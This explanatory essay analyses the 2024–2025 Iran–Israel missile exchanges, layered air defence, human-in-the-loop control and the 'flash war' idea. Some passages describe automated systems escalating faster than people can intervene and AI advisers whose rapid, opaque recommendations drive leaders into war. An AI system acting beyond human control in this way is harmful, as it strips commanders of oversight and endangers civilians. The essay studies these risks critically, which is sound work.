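# The Iran–Israel missile exchanges of 2024 and 2025: calibrated escalation and human control at machine speed

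## The three exchanges and the idea of a flash war

Iran and Israel have been enemies since the early 1980s, and for four decades they fought mostly indirectly. Iran supplied weapons to groups on Israel's borders, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel bombed Iranian officers and weapons in Syria and ran covert operations inside Iran. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel openly from its own territory for the first time, with more than 300 drones and missiles. The two states traded strikes again in October 2024 and fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. Another war began on 28 February 2026.

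In these exchanges, air-defence software tracked incoming weapons and calculated within seconds where they would land, while governments in 2024 took days or weeks to decide how to strike back. This difference in speed is relevant to what researchers of military automation call a flash war. Since the mid-2010s, they have worried that two automated forces might one day react to each other so fast that a war begins, or grows, before anyone can stop it.

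### From Damascus to the June 2025 war

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike destroyed a building beside Iran's embassy in Damascus. It killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missile programme and its dealings with allied armed groups. The most senior, General Mohammad Reza Zahedi, commanded the Guards' operations in Syria and Lebanon. Israel had hit Iranian targets in Syria for years without provoking a major escalation. Israeli military intelligence expected no unusual response this time either, according to *Forged Under Fire* (2025), JINSA's study of the 2024 attacks. JINSA is a Washington institute that favours close US–Israeli defence ties.

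Iran responded with Operation True Promise on the night of 13–14 April. The usual count comes from the Israeli military. *Operational Update by IDF Spokesperson, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari* lists about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. JINSA gives a range of 110 to 130 for the ballistic missiles, but the published figures otherwise agree closely. Israel's chief of staff named the defence Iron Shield in a statement reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

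Moshe Patel, who heads Israel's missile defence organisation, gave a much larger total for the night when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in July 2024. The CSIS transcript, *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), records his total as more than 550 "articles". He counted about 340 in the main attack (120 ballistic missiles and almost 220 drones and cruise missiles). Osborne's *Defenses Faced 550 Missiles, Drones During Iranian Attack, Israel Says* reports that groups allied with Iran launched the other 200 or so. These groups fired from Lebanon, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The Jerusalem Post's *Gallant* (2024) records that Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, had already given a total of over 500 two days after the attack.

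The number of weapons launched by allied groups is the uncertain part of that total. The morning after the attack, Hagari spoke of "dozens" of rockets from Lebanon, while JINSA reports that the allied groups' weapons included up to 100 short-range rockets. The 320 or so weapons that Iran launched itself are the relevant figure for comparison with its later attacks.

Israel replied on 19 April, on a far smaller scale. By JINSA's account, Israeli jets outside Iran's borders fired long-range missiles at a single radar near the city of Isfahan. The radar belonged to an S-300, a Russian-made air defence system, and guarded a nuclear facility. Other accounts are less definite. USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* (2024) left the targets, weapons and damage open and noted that Iranian officials spoke only of small drones, which they said they had shot down. CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air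 Conflict, One Week In* pointed to unconfirmed images of the Sparrow, a ballistic missile that an aircraft carries aloft and releases. Israel did not claim the strike. JINSA wrote more than a year later than the other two and gives the most specific version. (Some American accounts date the strike 18 April, which it still was in Washington.)

The October exchange followed a series of killings. Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, in Tehran on 31 July. On 27 September it killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in Beirut, along with Abbas Nilforoushan, a Revolutionary Guards commander. On 1 October Iran launched Operation True Promise 2. *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024) puts the number of ballistic missiles at about 180, and JINSA puts it at up to 200. Iran sent no drones or cruise missiles this time. USIP's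 *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel* cites an early Pentagon assessment that the attack was about twice the size of April's. That comparison fits only the ballistic missiles, since the total number of drones and missiles fell by more than a third. Even the number of ballistic missiles was closer to one and a half times April's.

Israel did not reply until 26 October, in an operation it called Days of Repentance. *Operation Days of Repentance*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes three waves of strikes by around 100 aircraft, including drones. *Israel Strikes Iran in Retaliation*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), says the Israeli jets launched ballistic missiles from Iraqi airspace. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted around 20 target locations, including four S-300 batteries and sites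 of Iran's missile and drone industry.

The June 2025 war began on 13 June with Operation Rising Lion, an Israeli air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, and ended with a ceasefire on 24 June. Iran's response, True Promise 3, was a long series of attacks rather than a single large one. By Israeli counts, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones over the twelve days.

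The dates give one measurement relevant to speed, the reply interval, which is the time between one side's attack and the other side's reply. Iran took twelve days to reply to the Damascus strike, and Israel took five to reply to the April attack. Iran's next attack came four days after Nasrallah's death, though two months after Haniyeh's, and Israel replied 25 days later. In June 2025, Iran began its reply within a day.

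### The weapons and the defences

Iran used three kinds of weapon, which differ most in how long they take to arrive. Its one-way attack drones are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target. The main type, the Shahed-136, carries 45 kilograms and needs five to eight hours to reach Israel. A cruise missile also flies like an aircraft, usually low and under jet power, and takes one to two and a half hours, depending on the launch site. A ballistic missile's rocket motor burns only at the start, and the missile then coasts along a high arc. It climbs into space before gravity pulls it down at several times the speed of sound (Fortune, 2024). JINSA puts the flight from Iran at 12 minutes.

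JINSA gives the distance as roughly 1,600 kilometres, so those times imply average speeds of 200 to 320 kilometres an hour for the drones and about 8,000 for the ballistic missiles. These figures are rough, and they are too high for weapons launched from western Iran. The ballistic missiles that Iran fired in 2024 also carry heavier payloads, of 450 to 750 kilograms, at least ten times the Shahed's.

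Because the speeds differ so much, Iran had to stagger its April launches to make the weapons arrive together. The drones left first, the cruise missiles several hours later and the ballistic missiles last. A group of weapons timed to arrive at about the same moment is called a salvo. Its usual purpose is saturation, which means sending more weapons at once than the defence can engage. In October Iran left out the slow weapons, and the time between the first launch and the first arrivals fell from hours to minutes.

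Israel uses a layered defence against such salvos, with several interceptor systems that engage the same attack at different heights and distances. An interceptor is a missile built to destroy an incoming missile or drone.

- Iron Dome forms the lowest layer. It engages short-range rockets, artillery shells and drones at up to 70 kilometres, and according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* it saves interceptors by holding fire when a rocket will land on open ground.
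- David's Sling, which the Israeli company Rafael developed with American support, is the medium-range layer in the account of The National Interest (2024).
- Arrow 2 engages ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere as they come down. The Arrow programme dates from the 1980s, when, as The Jerusalem Post (2024) recalls, Iraq and other states were acquiring Scud missiles that could reach Israel.
- Arrow 3, the top layer, meets ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Patel dates its first interception in combat to 9 November 2023, against a missile from Yemen.
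- THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is an American ground-based system that strikes ballistic missiles late in their descent. The United States sent a battery to Israel in mid-October 2024, too late for either of that year's Iranian attacks.
- SM-3 is an American interceptor that warships fire at ballistic missiles in space. The US Navy first used it in combat during the April 2024 attack.

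In April 2024, Israeli, American, British, French, Jordanian and Saudi fighter jets also flew out to intercept the drones and cruise missiles, many of them far from Israel's borders. The pilots had hours to do this. Fighter pilots can't stop ballistic missiles, so defending against those depends on interceptor missiles and the software that directs them.

### In the loop and on the loop

That software, the battle management system, tracks incoming weapons, predicts where they will land and recommends which interceptor to fire. The mode the crew chooses determines how much it may do without their approval. The standard terms for describing this come from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own.

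In April 2015, Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, explained three terms for human control of weapons to United Nations delegates in Geneva. The centre published his remarks as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine fires by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Scharre applied these labels to tasks rather than whole weapons, since one battery may track targets with no human involvement and still need permission to shoot.

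Scharre told the delegates that at least 30 countries already had defences with an on-the-loop mode, because rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in numbers too great for human operators to handle. "Machine speed" means a tempo that computers set, in seconds or less, at which a person can at most approve or veto.

The labels indicate who has to act before a weapon fires, but not whether that person understands the situation. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, illustrates this with two Patriot air defence accidents from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the first, the Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The operator, who was in the loop, accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. In the second, nine days later, interference had produced a false missile track. The operator switched the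 battery to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired at once. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

### Escalation as a choice

Strategists have long described the growth of a conflict as a ladder, with each rung a higher level of violence. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew the best-known version in 1965, with 44 rungs from the first political quarrel to all-out nuclear war. The metaphor implies that leaders choose each step and can stop on any rung. CSIS's April 2024 analysis used it in this sense, arguing that leaders step onto the ladder willingly rather than simply stumbling into war, though they may then set off dynamics that they cannot easily undo.

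In calibrated escalation, a state uses more force than before but chooses the size, targets and accompanying signals so that the other side can stop. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards claimed that Iran had limited its April 2024 attack in this way, saying it "could have been very extensive". A low casualty count cannot establish whether Iran intended this restraint, because a good defence could have produced much the same result against an attack meant to cause heavy damage.

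Leaders need time to calibrate their responses, and a flash war would take that time away. Before the next strike, someone has to find out what the last one did, weigh a response and get a message across.

### From flash crash to flash war

The term comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the start to one automated order, which sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to the order, and prices dropped. Scharre notes that other researchers have heavily disputed this account, and that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. The analyses agree, however, that automated trading at least made the fall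 worse.

Scharre applied the comparison to weapons in his Geneva talk on 13 April 2015. He warned that autonomous weapons interacting with each other and with an unpredictable environment could produce outcomes nobody had foreseen, and that "a 'flash war' would benefit no one". He may not have coined the phrase. *A security perspective*, his paper for the UN's disarmament office, lists earlier and parallel warnings from 2014 onwards by John Borrie, Michael Carl Haas, Alexander Velez-Green and others. By 2018 the argument had reached a general readership through Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second*.

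The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer worked out the mechanism in more detail. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, have swarms of armed drones in mind. With Scharre's point about secret algorithms added at the fifth step, the chain runs as follows:

1. Two rival states both field weapons that can attack without a person's approval. Each fears losing to a faster opponent, since a remote link costs up to a few seconds and human deliberation costs minutes.
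2. A political crisis brings the two forces close together.
3. Something happens that looks like an attack. It may be sunlight that a sensor registers as a rocket flame, an abrupt manoeuvre or a plain malfunction.
4. One side's software reacts within a split second, by evading or by shooting back, because weapons that hesitate may not survive.
5. The other side's software reacts to that reaction. Neither military could have rehearsed the encounter, because neither knows the other's code.
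6. Violence rises from crisis to war, or from a small war to a larger one, before commanders grasp what is happening, and nobody stands above the two sides who could halt them.

The comparison with the stock market fails at the last step, where war is more dangerous because, as Scharre puts it, there is no arbiter to call "time out". Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, and a regulator who can impose them on everyone. On a single day in August 2015, these breakers tripped more than 1,000 times.

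Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the Cold War, when early-warning systems several times falsely reported nuclear attacks. People were able to check and hold back because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Iran's ballistic missiles take 12 minutes to reach Israel, which is just inside that range.

Altmann and Sauer expect the flash-war mechanism to work only where both sides have autonomous weapons. Scharre makes an exception for purely defensive automation, which he thinks probably makes war less likely because an attacker gains less by striking first. He fears autonomous weapons that both sides use offensively.

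Other writers use the term more loosely. In *The Machine Beneath*, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), all American officers, tell a fictional story in which China and the United States fight a nuclear war in under two hours although neither has deployed a fully autonomous weapon. A fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel at 4.35 a.m. Each government's AI adviser interprets the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, and leaders approve every step their adviser recommends. By 6.24 a.m., millions are dead. The danger, in their view, lies in advice that arrives too fast and is too opaque for anyone to question. More recently, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton describe both routes to a flash war in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Machines may escalate against machines, or commanders short of time may defer to a machine until their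 approval is a formality.

The two routes require different evidence. A flash war in the strict sense starts or escalates because automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene, and it would be visible in the timing of the shots. Leaders could defer to a machine's advice even if they took several days to reply, and detecting that would require knowing what they read and whom they believed.

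The missile exchanges between Iran and Israel from April 2024 to June 2025 are a real case for testing these ideas. Software ran much of the defence at machine speed, against some of the largest missile salvos in history, while political leaders chose when to attack and when to stop. If those leaders kept control of the escalation, the reason may be that people can control a war even when its defence runs faster than they can think, or that the conditions for a flash war were never all present.

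## Three readings of what the exchanges show

Analysts disagree about what these exchanges show. The control reading is that political leaders decided how far to go, and automated defence gave them time to decide. The failed-attack reading is that Iran meant to do serious damage, but interception, faulty missiles and luck kept the toll low. The no-test reading is that the exchanges reveal little about flash wars, because no automated force on either side could strike back without a human decision.

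The control and failed-attack readings both developed soon after the April 2024 attack, in short analyses from American think tanks. The no-test reading has no comparable source. It takes the conditions that writers who warn of flash wars think such a war would require and applies them to Iran and Israel, which is an inference from their work.

### Leaders in control, with time to think

Shaan Shaikh, then deputy director of the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, wrote the April 2024 analysis in which leaders climb the escalation ladder willingly. Countries "do not just stumble into war", in his words, and missile defence eases the pressure on governments to respond at once or to excess. Combined with a theory of how leaders behave, which political scientists developed separately, his remarks give the following argument:

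1. Governments, not weapons, took each step from one level of violence to the next.
2. Interceptors and the software that directs them stopped most of what reached Israel, so the attack did little harm.
3. A government that has suffered little harm can wait, consult its allies and choose a smaller reply.
4. Leaders value that freedom and therefore avoid handing the decision to a machine.
5. Automating the interceptions therefore left people in control of the escalation, and even made their control easier to use.

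The argument depends mostly on the claim about waiting. A ballistic missile arrives before a cabinet can debate anything. If the defence stops it, ministers can meet the next day with little damage to answer for, and outsiders have time to reach them. The Biden administration used the days after the April attack to lobby for a small Israeli reply, and Israel notified Washington before it struck. Shaikh doubted Iran's claim to have repelled the strike but took it as a sign that Iran would not respond.

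Shaikh offered no evidence of what Israel would have done after a more damaging attack, so the link between light damage and a small reply is a plausible inference from one case. He also made only modest claims for what defence had achieved, calling the result a return to a "tenuous status quo".

The theory about leaders comes from *Untied Hands*, in which the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid commitments they cannot back out of, because these might drag them into a war they do not want. He thinks this explains why crises almost never grow into inadvertent wars. Reiter is disputing an idea made popular by Thomas Schelling, an American Cold War strategist. Schelling thought that a state could make a threat believable by tying its own hands, and that it could win concessions through brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk that a crisis will get out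 of control. A summary of the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) adds that states rarely "let mad leaders come to power or computers start wars".

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and once Reiter's student, extends the argument to machines in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The article is about AI and nuclear stability, so it applies to Iran and Israel only by analogy. Horowitz calls a rivalry stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, so any war between them would be deliberate. He argues that many predictions that AI will upset this stability assume governments will act against their own strong preferences. Leaders avoid commitments that limit their choices about escalation, and militaries want full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction.

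Horowitz also describes how automation might give leaders more time. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner adds minutes before impact, which may let people reason slowly instead of relying on a snap judgement. Shaikh's point is about the time between an attack and the government's reply, which successful interception can extend by days.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz distinguished two meanings of war at machine speed. An autonomous aircraft may fight faster than any pilot while still flying a mission that people gave it. A regional commander who let an algorithm choose the targets, sensors and weapons for a whole campaign would be giving up judgement, and Horowitz thinks this is what people really fear. He expects leaders to resist such delegation because they want "off ramps", ways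 of stopping short of a war they did not choose. He also suspects, from a forecasting project he worked on about a decade ago, that analysts inflate the risk of escalation. An air defence battery that picks its interceptors in seconds looks much more like the aircraft than the delegated campaign, though Horowitz does not make this comparison.

Horowitz thinks that a government that wants control may still delegate it if it fears losing its leaders or weapons before it can respond. It might adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming weapons land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to fire. He worries most about nuclear states that doubt they could still retaliate after a first strike, such as North Korea. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a similar incentive could apply to its conventional missiles. Israel killed senior Iranian commanders at the start of the June 2025 war, and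 a government that expects this to happen again has a reason to let its missile units fire without orders from the top. This makes Iran a harder case for the control reading than the United States would be.

Horowitz has expressed more concern elsewhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* records him warning of a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional military autonomy. In the podcast he raised an objection to his own view: many small AI components, each fairly reliable, might interact across a military in ways that nobody can measure. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis or hamper them by narrowing their options. Scharre and Horowitz agree on this, although Scharre helped to popularise the flash-war warning and Horowitz doubts much of the alarm.

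Other analysts have extended the control reading to the June 2025 war. The RUSI guest commentary *Why Israel and Iran had Decided to Avoid a Long War* attributes the end of the fighting to strategic concerns on each side. The EU Institute for Security Studies (2025) observes that Iran reduced its missile attacks over the twelve days, concentrated on precision and did not mobilise allied armed groups. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, Iran hit Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, to signal that a longer war would hurt Washington and its Arab allies. These choices look like calibrated escalation, but the institute thinks Iran may have been preparing for a war of attrition. In that case, Iran was saving its strength rather than giving Israel a way to stop.

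### An attack that failed

In *Tehran's Strike Was Not Symbolic, and It Can Happen Again*, written for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, Can Kasapoğlu rejected the view that Iran had staged the April attack to save face while sparing Israel. He argued from the way Iran had arranged its weapons that the drones were meant to saturate and distract the defences ahead of the ballistic missiles, which Iran intended to do the most damage, chiefly to air bases. Russia had used the same pattern against Ukraine.

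In *Iran's Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, Brian Carter and Frederick Kagan argue that Iran designed the attack "to succeed, not to fail". They compare Israel's defence with Ukraine's, which had been intercepting only about 16 percent of Russian ballistic missiles in recent large strikes. Iranian planners probably expected Israel to do better, but not to stop more than 90 percent of so large a salvo. At the Ukrainian rate, about 100 of 120 working missiles would have got through, but only a few did.

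Carter and Kagan also explain why Iran could have misjudged the defence so badly. Israel and its partners had more interceptors than Ukraine and roughly 1,000 kilometres of warning distance. They also sent up hundreds of combat aircraft, which Ukraine had never been able to do on that scale. Those aircraft and ground-based defences destroyed every drone and cruise missile before it reached Israel's own missile-defence umbrella, so the slow weapons never distracted the crews handling the ballistic missiles.

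Shaikh also cites an American official's estimate that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed at launch or in flight. He adds that Iran's reputation for restraint has misled people before. When Iran fired missiles at Al-Asad, an air base in Iraq that housed American troops, in January 2020, early reports suggested that it had deliberately avoided killing anyone. More than 100 Americans turned out to have traumatic brain injuries, and Shaikh thinks it a miracle that none died. He says Iran "somewhat" wanted to limit Israeli casualties in April 2024.

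The failed-attack reading comes down to these steps:

1. Iran mixed and timed its weapons as Russia does when it wants ballistic missiles to get through.
2. Its planners had reason to expect many more hits than they got.
3. Technical failures and an unexpectedly strong defence made up the difference, and Iran's leaders chose neither.
4. The low toll is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a similar attack could end much worse.

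The inference about what the planners expected is the least certain step in the argument. Carter and Kagan draw it from the design of the attack and say "likely" throughout. A government that wanted an impressive display and assumed most of its weapons would fail might also have copied the Russian pattern.

Even the contacts between Washington and Tehran before the attack fit both readings. Shaikh lists them among the signs that Iran wanted to limit casualties. Kasapoğlu considers the reported contacts a sign of failed deterrence, because Washington seemed to be negotiating the size of an attack it should have deterred. He also thinks drone and missile warfare favours the attacker even when most weapons fail. The press estimated that the one-night defence cost about $1.2 billion, and another attempt could be worthwhile if even a small share of missiles got through. He expected Iran to try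 again, and it did within six months.

If the failed-attack reading is right, leaders had less control than the outcome suggests. Calibrated escalation requires them to choose roughly how much harm an attack will do, but Iran's leaders could choose only what to launch. The harm depended on how reliable their missiles were, how well Israel's interceptors performed and where the remaining warheads fell. In April those warheads hit a military base. Carter and Kagan warn that several missiles landing on Tel Aviv or Haifa could cause significant civilian casualties. Had that happened, an Israeli cabinet would have had far less freedom to wait.

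### No test of a flash war

Warnings about flash wars usually concern machines that can attack as well as defend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which several nations automate their defence systems and an error sets off "a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "automated retaliation systems" reacting to one another with missiles, as trading programs did with share sales in the 2010 flash crash. Altmann and Sauer also have in mind autonomous weapons on both sides.

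The no-test reading adds the factual premise that the only systems that could fire by themselves in the exchanges between Iran and Israel were air defences. They could destroy a missile or drone in flight but could not attack the country that had launched it, and governments ordered each new attack. One side's machines therefore could not start a wider war by triggering the other side's. This means the absence of a flash war is not evidence that people could have stopped one, just as a calm day in a market where people place every order is not evidence that trading programs are safe.

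Scharre's view of air defence supports this reading, although he was speaking generally. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he described automated air and missile defence as a very narrow domain of machine control that has existed since at least the 1980s. He expects this domain to grow over several decades until thousands of drones on both sides react to each other along a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, who could change the general plan but not intervene in real time. By his description, the Iran–Israel exchanges belong to the narrow domain that already exists.

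Scharre also sees a risk in letting machines retaliate, because he is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as soldiers do. A soldier can follow an order to use force in self-defence without starting a war, even if nobody can spell out in advance what the order requires. Operating a battery that only shoots down incoming missiles does not require interpreting such an order.

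A machine's goal matters too. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argue that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may select escalation as its best immediate move, even if this leads to a wider war. A battle management system for missile defence can fulfil its purpose without harming anyone on the other side. By this reasoning, Israel's air defences lacked both the means and the aim that would make an automated force dangerous in this way.

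Defence and attack may not stay so separate, however. *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, by the retired American general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, describes autonomous warfare as already emerging, mainly in eastern Ukraine and to a lesser degree in the Middle East, whereas Scharre spoke of decades. In a passage that appears in Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, Petraeus and Flanagan warn that autonomous defences may "respond in kind" to an attack at machine speed. Intercepting a missile adds no new strike to the war, but if a defence also fired automatically at the launcher in the other country, it would add one, and the no-test reading would no longer apply.

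The no-test reading also covers only flash wars in the strict sense, not the other route, in which leaders defer to a machine's advice, as in the story by Price and colleagues. Brown, Gould and Hamilton think human involvement might then delay escalation without preventing it, and they point out that human investors worsened the 2010 crash by selling as prices fell. Governments ordered every Iranian and Israeli attack, but that does not rule out this kind of failure.

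### How recent writers use the Iranian wars

Most writers who connect Iran with the fear of runaway escalation have in mind the 2026 war, in which American and Israeli forces used AI to find and process targets. An article in The Jerusalem Post instead presents the June 2025 war as fully mature AI-enabled warfare, with less dependence on central command. It links weapons that operate without human oversight to a risk of unintended escalation. The opening of that war only weakly supports this worry, because the attack, though sudden for Iran, followed a plan that people had prepared for months. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes small explosive drones striking Iranian radars minutes before more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked. Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden the drones inside Iran months earlier.

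Two commentaries on American strikes in 2026 make the case for alarm. World Policy Conference's *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran* warns that AI shortens the time for decisions, sidelines human judgement and so raises the danger of rapid escalation. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* links civilian deaths in the strikes to a wider fear that errors in algorithms will cascade into accidental conflict. Bad targeting data can certainly kill civilians in a war that governments have chosen to fight, but we would need further evidence to show that such errors also escalated the war against its leaders' wishes.

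AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes the opposite view. It finds no link between the feared scenarios and either the decision to start the 2026 war or the use of AI in it. It mentions a military analysis that called the fighting a "90-second war" because each cycle of finding and striking a target was so short, yet those cycles continued for months. The commentary still expects the first direct clash between opposing military AIs to occur in a real crisis, with miscalculation almost certain, and raises concerns about weapons that leave leaders only minutes to respond.

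American officials insist that people remained in charge. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the moderator noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, had said that humans make the final decision on strikes. That establishes that people approved the strikes, but not how long they thought before doing so. In Tom O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and the former official Steven Feldstein says that leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. The war was still unresolved in November 2026, so leaders can evidently keep the power to decide and still fail to end a war they started.

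### Where the readings meet and part

Carter and Kagan combine the control reading with the failed-attack reading. They believe Iran very likely wanted to cause significant damage, but less than would trigger a massive Israeli response. A government can deliberately set such a limit and still need its opponent's defences to be strong, or luck, to stay within it.

The control reading depends on part of the failed-attack reading, because interceptors could ease the pressure on Israel's leaders only if the missiles would otherwise have done serious harm. If Iran had aimed to miss, there would have been little damage to prevent, and the defence would have gained them little time.

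The control and no-test readings agree that governments ordered the attacks. On the control reading, this suggests that people can stay in control as war speeds up. On the no-test reading, people stayed in control because the fast machines could not attack, so the exchanges don't show what would happen with machines that can. Reiter and Horowitz's theory suggests a reply, which is that leaders on both sides may have kept machines from retaliating because they dislike delegating such decisions. In that case, the machines' inability to attack was itself a result of human control. How long leaders maintain that limit would then depend on whether they come to fear losing a fast war more than they want to make the decisions themselves.

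All three readings can therefore be true in a modest form: leaders chose the attacks, the defence kept the toll down, and no machine could retaliate. The strong forms cannot. Iran did not both choose the low toll and try its best to prevent it, and the exchanges cannot refute the fear of flash wars if they never tested it. Five points decide how much of each reading survives:

- The intent behind the attacks. Iran and Israel may have chosen weapons, targets and warnings to limit the harm, or Iran may have accepted far more destruction than it achieved.
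- The division of decisions between machines and people. The control reading requires that people made the choices that mattered and did more than approve what software proposed.
- The durability of the defence. If larger or repeated salvos wear it down, leaders lose the time that it gave them.
- The durability of the limits. Contributors to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) thought that the pause of June 2025 could be the prelude to a wider war, which came within nine months.
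- The relevance to flash wars. This depends on which conditions for automated escalation were present, and on why the others were absent.

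## Were the 2024 attacks and replies designed to be limited?

Calling an attack limited can mean three things. The attack was limited in aim if the leaders who ordered it meant to do less harm than they could have. It was limited in effect if it did little harm, whatever they intended. It was understood as limited if the other side believed the fighting could stop there. Calibrated escalation requires a limited aim and an opponent who recognises it.

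Iran and Israel each struck twice in the 2024 exchanges. Most of the evidence about intent concerns Iran's April attack, and much of it comes from officials who had reasons to slant their accounts. After the attack failed, it suited Tehran to have people think it had held back, and it suited Washington to have them think American planning had defeated a serious assault. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Communications Advisor* (2024), the adviser, John Kirby, rejected Iran's version of events and asked Congress for more money for Israel's defences in the same opening statement. Each government's words and actions before the result was known are therefore better evidence of intent than its later statements.

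### Iran's warnings before the April attack

Iran gave up the advantage of surprise. Within a day of the Damascus strike, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei promised to punish Israel, according to JINSA. On 5 April The New York Times reported, citing Iranian sources, that Iran would strike directly rather than through its allies. Khamenei repeated the threat on 10 April. JINSA treats this loss of speed and surprise as perhaps the most important sign that Iran wanted to avoid a wider war.

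An American official rejected that inference in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024), held the day after the attack. The official said Iran had needed the time for its own preparations and had not meant to help anyone else prepare. Both explanations could be true. The threats were also meant for Iranians. Saeed Azimi, a Tehran journalist writing for the Stimson Center, describes days of rallies by hardliners demanding retaliation. Meanwhile, the foreign ministry and the armed forces worked on a plan that would satisfy them without starting a full war with Israel and the United States.

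Iran also sent private messages. It has no diplomatic relations with the United States, so Switzerland represents American interests in Tehran. Around midnight on 2 April, Iran summoned the Swiss chargé d'affaires and, according to Azimi's sources, told Washington that a response was imminent and the United States should stay out. Turkey's foreign minister later carried messages between Iran and the United States. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, cites a Reuters report that Oman also relayed an Iranian assurance that the attack would be non-lethal and would target a military facility.

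The best-known warning is the one Iran says it gave its neighbours. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, said Iran had told them about 72 hours ahead that its response was "certain, legitimate, and irrevocable" (Malay Mail, 2024). He also said Iran had told the White House that its operations would be "limited, minimal" (L'Orient Today, *Iran says informed US of limited attack on Israel*). When a reporter asked about the 72 hours on a press call, an American official said this was "absolutely not true". Kirby said the next day that messages had gone both ways, but that Iran had never told Washington or anyone else the timing, the targets or the type of response.

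These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The official who denied the 72-hour notice also said that the Iranians had been very clear they would respond, and they could have done so without saying when. The accounts disagree on whether Iran gave details. JINSA cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iranian officials told Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states the outline and timing of the attack two days ahead, so that those states could protect civilian flights, and that this information soon reached Washington. Other sources told JINSA's researchers or the press of similar warnings to Jordan, Iraq and Turkey. When a reporter pointed out that Turkey and Iraq, both American partners, were among the sources of the story, Kirby could not explain the discrepancy.

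Some advance notice therefore seems likely, despite the flat denial. The claim that Iran promised a minimal attack has weaker support, since it depends on Iran's own account and the report about Oman. Even a sincere promise would have been hard to interpret, because Iranian officials contradicted one another. The American official complained that the foreign minister would say something completely different from his colleagues. Kasapoğlu noticed the same split after the attack, when the Revolutionary Guards threatened Israel while the foreign ministry tried to keep the conflict from growing.

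The timing of Iran's announcement that it had finished makes it better evidence. Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the UN Security Council, records a post by Iran's UN mission saying that "the matter can be deemed concluded" but that Iran's response to another Israeli "mistake" would be considerably more severe. JINSA dates the post to immediately after Iran fired its last missiles. The White House received a similar message through the Swiss while the attack was still going on. Iran could not yet have known how badly the missiles had done, so the announcement was not an excuse for their failure. Iran wanted the exchange to end after its own attack, though this does not show how much damage it wanted to do.

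In its *Letter dated 13 April 2024 from the Permanent Representative* (2024), Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN justified the attack legally as self-defence against Israeli "military objectives" and said Iran sought no escalation. A later Iranian Foreign Ministry text claimed that the armed forces had acted precisely and carefully to prevent harm to civilians.

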